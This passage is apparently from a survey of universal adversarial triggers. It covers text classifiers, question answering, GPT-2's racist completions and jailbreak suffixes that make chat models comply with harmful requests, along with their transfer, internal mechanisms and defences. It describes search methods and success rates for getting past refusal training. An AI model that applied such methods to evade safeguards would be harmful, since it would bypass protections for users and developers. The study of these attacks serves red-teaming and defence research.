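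Whether a defence removes the attack also depends on why the trigger works. Neural attention distillation, which retrains a suspect network on clean images and corrects its internal activations, cut the success rate of BackWeak's trigger from 100.0% to 5.8% on the ResNet-34 teacher and from 97.5% to 3.3% on its student. It also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 88.0% to 70.7%, but the student's by only four points. Wang and Zhao expect ADBA and SCAR to survive this defence better than BackWeak, because a pattern that fools clean networks doesn't depend on the tampered weights that the defence repairs.

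## Universal triggers and suffixes for language models, 2019 to 2026

A universal trigger is a fixed piece of text that changes a language model's output on many different inputs, without any tampering with the model's training. Researchers who attack text models usually use "trigger" in this sense, not for backdoors. Two groups developed the idea in parallel in 2019, both starting from universal perturbations for images.

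### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. An attacker can raise a red value in a photograph from 120 to 121, but a slight change to the embedding of "teapot" gives a vector that no longer corresponds to a word. Texts also differ in length, so a pattern of fixed size doesn't fit them all.

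In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019), Gao and Oates add the same small vector to the embedding of every token in a text of any length. This is the closest counterpart to an image perturbation, and it keeps a size limit like ε. But the shifted vectors generally don't match any real token, so someone who can only type text can't use the attack.

Most researchers instead add a short sequence of whole tokens before or after every input. If $a$ is the sequence, the attacker wants to solve

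$$\min_{a \in V^m} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L(a \oplus x,\, t),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $m$ is the number of added tokens, ⊕ joins two pieces of text and $t$ is the target label. This is the objective for a targeted image perturbation, with a limit on length in place of a limit on size. For a model that writes text, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the kind of text the attacker wants.

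The attacker can't take small gradient steps through a list of words, but the gradient can still rank possible replacements. Swapping a token with embedding $e$ for one with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by roughly

$$(e' - e)^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$, averaged over a batch of inputs. Suppose $g = (2, -1)$ and $e = (1, 1)$. A candidate at $(0, 2)$ has an estimated change of −3, and one at $(2, 2)$ has +1, so the first looks better. One gradient gives an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough, because two embeddings may be far apart and the loss isn't linear.

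Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, instead took an ordinary gradient step from the current embedding and then moved to the nearest real word. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, tried a similar method and found that the ranking converged faster.

### The first results

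Behjati and colleagues attacked three networks that sort news articles into four categories: world, business, sports, and science and technology. All three were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, with different numbers of adversarial words at the start of each article.

| Network | No words | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93.4 | 49.7 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
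| LSTM with averaged outputs | 92.8 | 87.9 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93.2 | 89.1 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

The test set has equal numbers of articles in each category, so a classifier that gives every article the same label would be 25% accurate. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. The drop from 93% to 50% with a single word, highlighted in the paper's summary, happened only on the plain LSTM and only with the word at the start of the article. With one word at the end, that network's accuracy was 88.7%.

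Wallace and colleagues covered more tasks, beginning with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review would be a trivial attack. Three added words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Transformers were vulnerable too. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that five tokens cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer, from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews.

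The second task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence. They chose the words using two models, ESIM and DA, and tested whether the words also worked on a third, DA-ELMo. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five best words for each relation.

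| Correct relation | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

A single word reduced accuracy on entailment examples almost to zero, even for the model not used in the search. Accuracy on contradiction examples was much harder to reduce.

For question answering, the attackers used models that answer by selecting a few words from a given paragraph. They put the trigger in front of the paragraph and included in it an answer they had chosen in advance, such as the same city for every "where" question. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave exactly that answer. The model they attacked did so for 31.6% of "why" questions and 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The same triggers succeeded on 4.2% to 49.7% of questions with three other models.

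The paper's summary gives 72% for "why" questions, a figure that comes from one of the other models. Wallace and colleagues had removed tokens from the trigger and queried that model to find the most effective shorter version, so the result is not a pure test of transfer. The data also contain only 155 "why" questions.

Finally, they searched for a sequence that would make OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 produce racist text. With a six-token sequence in front of the input, 63 of 100 samples from the 117-million-parameter version contained an explicitly racist statement. The sequence includes the name of a racial group, but that word alone led to such statements in only 2 of 100 samples. On a version three times as large, the sequence produced such statements 58% of the time.

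### Shortcuts in the training data

The one-word triggers for inference turned out to have a simple explanation. Some words appear far more often in sentences with one label than with the others, and Wallace and colleagues measured this by pointwise mutual information:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{word},\, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}.$$

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of second sentences, a third of all pairs are contradictions, and 0.9% of all pairs are contradictions that contain the word. The ratio is 0.009/0.0033, or 2.7, and its logarithm is about 1. If the word had nothing to do with the label, the logarithm would be 0.

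The word that most often turned entailment into contradiction was a negative pronoun, which also had the highest score for contradiction in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues then used high-scoring words as triggers without computing gradients. Three of these words lowered DA's accuracy on entailment to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The model had learned to rely on single words that correlate with a label in this dataset, without comparing the two sentences.

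A shortcut may also explain why the attack worked less well on contradictions. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, because the first sentence differs in each example.

Question answering models had a different shortcut. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its first word, such as "who" or "where", the attacked model chose the planted answer for 96% to 100% of questions. The model seems to select text that fits the type of question, as a planted name or date does. Word statistics explain much less here, since triggers built from the words that most often surround real answers worked only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

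If a trigger depends on what the model has learned about each class, an attacker might not need any real text to compute one. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by adapting the class impressions that Mopuri and colleagues had used for images. It searched for word sequences that the model confidently assigned to one class, then computed triggers on those sequences. On film reviews, the resulting three-word triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same as triggers computed from real reviews. On negative reviews, the two methods lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 8.1% and 7.9%, respectively.

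The match is partly due to overlap between the two methods' triggers, which share two of their three words for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. Singla and colleagues write that they excluded sentiment words, but the triggers for positive reviews contain plainly negative ones. Some of the drop may therefore be reasonable behaviour, since a person might also hesitate over a positive review that begins with negative words.

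### Suffixes for chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Zou and colleagues adapted the search by Wallace and colleagues to find suffixes that make these models comply. They reported that one suffix could work on many requests and on other companies' models.

The two parts of that result have held up differently. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, computed suffixes on 25 requests and measured how much they increased the share of harmful answers from 13 open models. Suffixes computed on the sets of models that Zou and colleagues had recommended transferred to some models but produced no average increase on others, including versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Suffixes didn't transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer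 to GPT-3.5 Turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The models that resisted had learned to refuse through preference optimisation, in which training rewards the better of several possible answers. They were hard to fool even with suffixes computed directly on them, which raised the larger Llama 2 model's share of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers looked almost as safe in ordinary tests but were much easier to attack. On those models, suffixes also worked on new requests, including ones about topics missing from the original 25.

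In the paper's title, "universal" means that a suffix works on every model. Many of these suffixes were universal in the sense used for images, where one pattern has to work on many inputs to one network, but they failed to transfer to other models. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and don't claim that transferable suffixes are impossible.

Most suffixes are only weakly universal, though. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model, each on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. A suffix can therefore be somewhat universal even when it is computed on only one request.

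A universal image can make a chat model that accepts pictures as well as text answer many different harmful requests. As described earlier, such images rarely transferred between models in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, though a later attack did much better. Schaeffer and colleagues describe text suffixes as transferable, in contrast to images, but Meade and colleagues' results make that contrast smaller. For models that match pictures with text, *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports universal perturbations that do transfer from one model to another.

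### What makes a suffix work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked inside the model for the difference between weak and strong suffixes. In a transformer, information moves between token positions only through attention. Just before the model starts its reply, the software inserts a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks failed. Copying the attention outputs at these positions from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

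They then measured how much each part of the input contributes at the last of these tokens. If $y$ is the total attention output there and $y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T^\top\, y}{\|y\|_2^2}.$$

The dominance values for all groups add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25.

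Computed suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as other added texts, including style instructions and human-written jailbreaks. In the later layers, the request contributed almost nothing. Dominance also correlated with universality. The rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The correlation held even for attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of attacks succeeding.

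Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, took a different measurement. They computed 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. In each model they found a refusal direction $r$, the average internal activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The push of a suffix is the amount by which it moves a request's activation back along this direction:

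$$\text{push} = (a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}})^\top r.$$

Push strongly predicted whether a suffix would work on a request it wasn't computed for. With the other factors at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the position of the request before the attack mattered even more. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

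These two accounts are compatible, because if the suffix crowds out the request at the point where the reply begins, the activation there should look less like that of a harmful request. Both studies used the same family of suffix attacks on open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in larger models or for other attacks.

### How far the comparison with images goes

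Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who co-wrote the 2016 image paper, also worked on the attack by Behjati and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues presented their triggers as universal perturbations adapted to text, and later researchers adapted those triggers to chat models. This shared history doesn't show that image and text attacks succeed for the same reasons, because the same method can find different weaknesses in different systems.

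The comparison with image perturbations is weakest on imperceptibility. A limit of 10 out of 255 keeps an image perturbation hard to see, while anyone who reads the input can see the added words. Most early triggers were also nonsense, which makes them easy to detect, as Zhang and colleagues note. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song and colleagues therefore generated phrases that read like ordinary English, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim. A natural phrase may escape suspicion, but it is still visible, and it can change what the text means, whereas a faint pattern doesn't change what a photograph shows.

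Text classifiers can also have dominant outputs. Science and technology was the dominant category in every untargeted attack for which Behjati and colleagues list the words. It was also the easiest category to reach in their targeted attacks. They suggest that technical words have a strong effect because they are rare in other kinds of news. In the speech network of Vadillo and colleagues, the dominant commands were also the easiest to force.

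A recent attack on models that return a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, also uses words tied to one answer. *FlipJev* (2026) computed one suffix for each of nine datasets. Together, the suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 new documents, or 43%, while a neutral note changed none. Eight of the nine suffixes contain a word for the negative answer, though none is a command. On one dataset, the universal suffix changed 63% of decisions, while a separate search for each document changed only 5%. The separate searches must have missed much better suffixes, since they could have found the universal one.

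A suffix that makes a chat model comply has to produce a different answer to each request, so the request can't act as mere noise, the way images seem to under a universal perturbation. Ben-Tov and colleagues' results suggest that the suffix outweighs the request only where the reply begins. The model must still use the request to write the rest.

In one respect, the evidence that these patterns are features is stronger for text than for images. Park and colleagues found that universal image perturbations contain little that helps a new network recognise real photographs. The trigger words for inference, by contrast, predict the labels of real examples in the dataset, which is why Wallace and colleagues could find them by counting. These words are features in both senses discussed for images, because the model responds to them and they carry information about the label, but they are still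 poor evidence of what a sentence means.

For chat models, *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that suffixes contain meaningful features too. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how much suffixes overlap, using sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into a large set of separate features. It compares the most active features for two suffixes by the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The index averaged 0.36 between suffixes computed on different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each list had 100 features, these values would correspond to about 53 and 17 shared features. This supports the idea of shared features, but random text is an easy baseline. A comparison with suffixes computed for a harmless purpose would show whether the overlap is related to refusal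 or just to this kind of search.

Attacks transfer unevenly between models, both for image classifiers and for language models, and transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. VGG-16 and VGG-F showed a similar imbalance in 2016. In the 2019 text experiments, transfer was strongest between models trained on the same dataset, where they could learn the same shortcuts. The ImageNet networks also shared their training data. Success rates aren't comparable between the two fields because changing a classifier's label is much easier than getting a chat model to give a harmful answer.

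As with images, an attacker can respond to a text defence by searching for new triggers. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) trained a classifier to respond strongly to trigger words they chose, in effect planting backdoors as bait. An attacker's search should then find these words, and a second network flags inputs that contain such a trigger. The defence detected up to 99% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean inputs in most cases. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later described triggers designed to evade it.

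*Universal Adversarial Triggers* proposes retraining models on the triggers it generates. This resembles the 2016 defence that used a fixed pool of image perturbations, which a newly computed pattern easily defeated. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead weaken the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the tokens just before the reply. On three models, this reduced the success rate of existing suffixes from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most about 2 points. But they had computed those suffixes for the unprotected models. As with image defences, the harder test is to compute new suffixes with the protection switched on.
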